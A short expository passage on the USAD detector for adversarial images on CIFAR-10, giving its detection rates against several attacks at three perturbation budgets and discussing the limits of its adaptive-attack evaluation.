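A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for signs that its inputs have been altered. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, using features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. It measures how widely the features are spread across the batch and how much each image's features vary when small random noise is added to the image. It flags the whole batch if the combined difference from the clean set exceeds a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

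The table shows how often it flagged batches of 50 adversarial CIFAR-10 images at three ℓ∞ budgets.

| Attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.0% | 84.2% | 98.7% |
| BIM | 21.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| PGD | 66.3% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 52.8% | 85.0% | 100% |
| AutoAttack | 29.8% | 100% | 100% |

Every image in these batches was adversarial, which makes detection easier. When 80% of the images were clean, the detection rate for PGD at ε = 4/255 fell from 100% to 35.0%. A harmless change in the kind of images users send can also trigger a false alarm.

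The attacks in the table were not designed to evade the detector. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues gave a PGD attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector. The attacker maximised the classification loss minus the detector's statistic, again at ε = 4/255. This reduced the detection rate from 100% to 81.8% for batches of 10 images, but the detector still caught every batch of 30 or more.

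A stronger attacker might do better, because the iterative attacks ran for only five steps and the formula fixed the balance between the two goals, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the best one. Zhou and colleagues also tested the detector against Sparse-PGD, but their attacker with access to the detector used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, so that test doesn't show how well the detector would catch a sparse attacker who chose pixels and colours to avoid detection.
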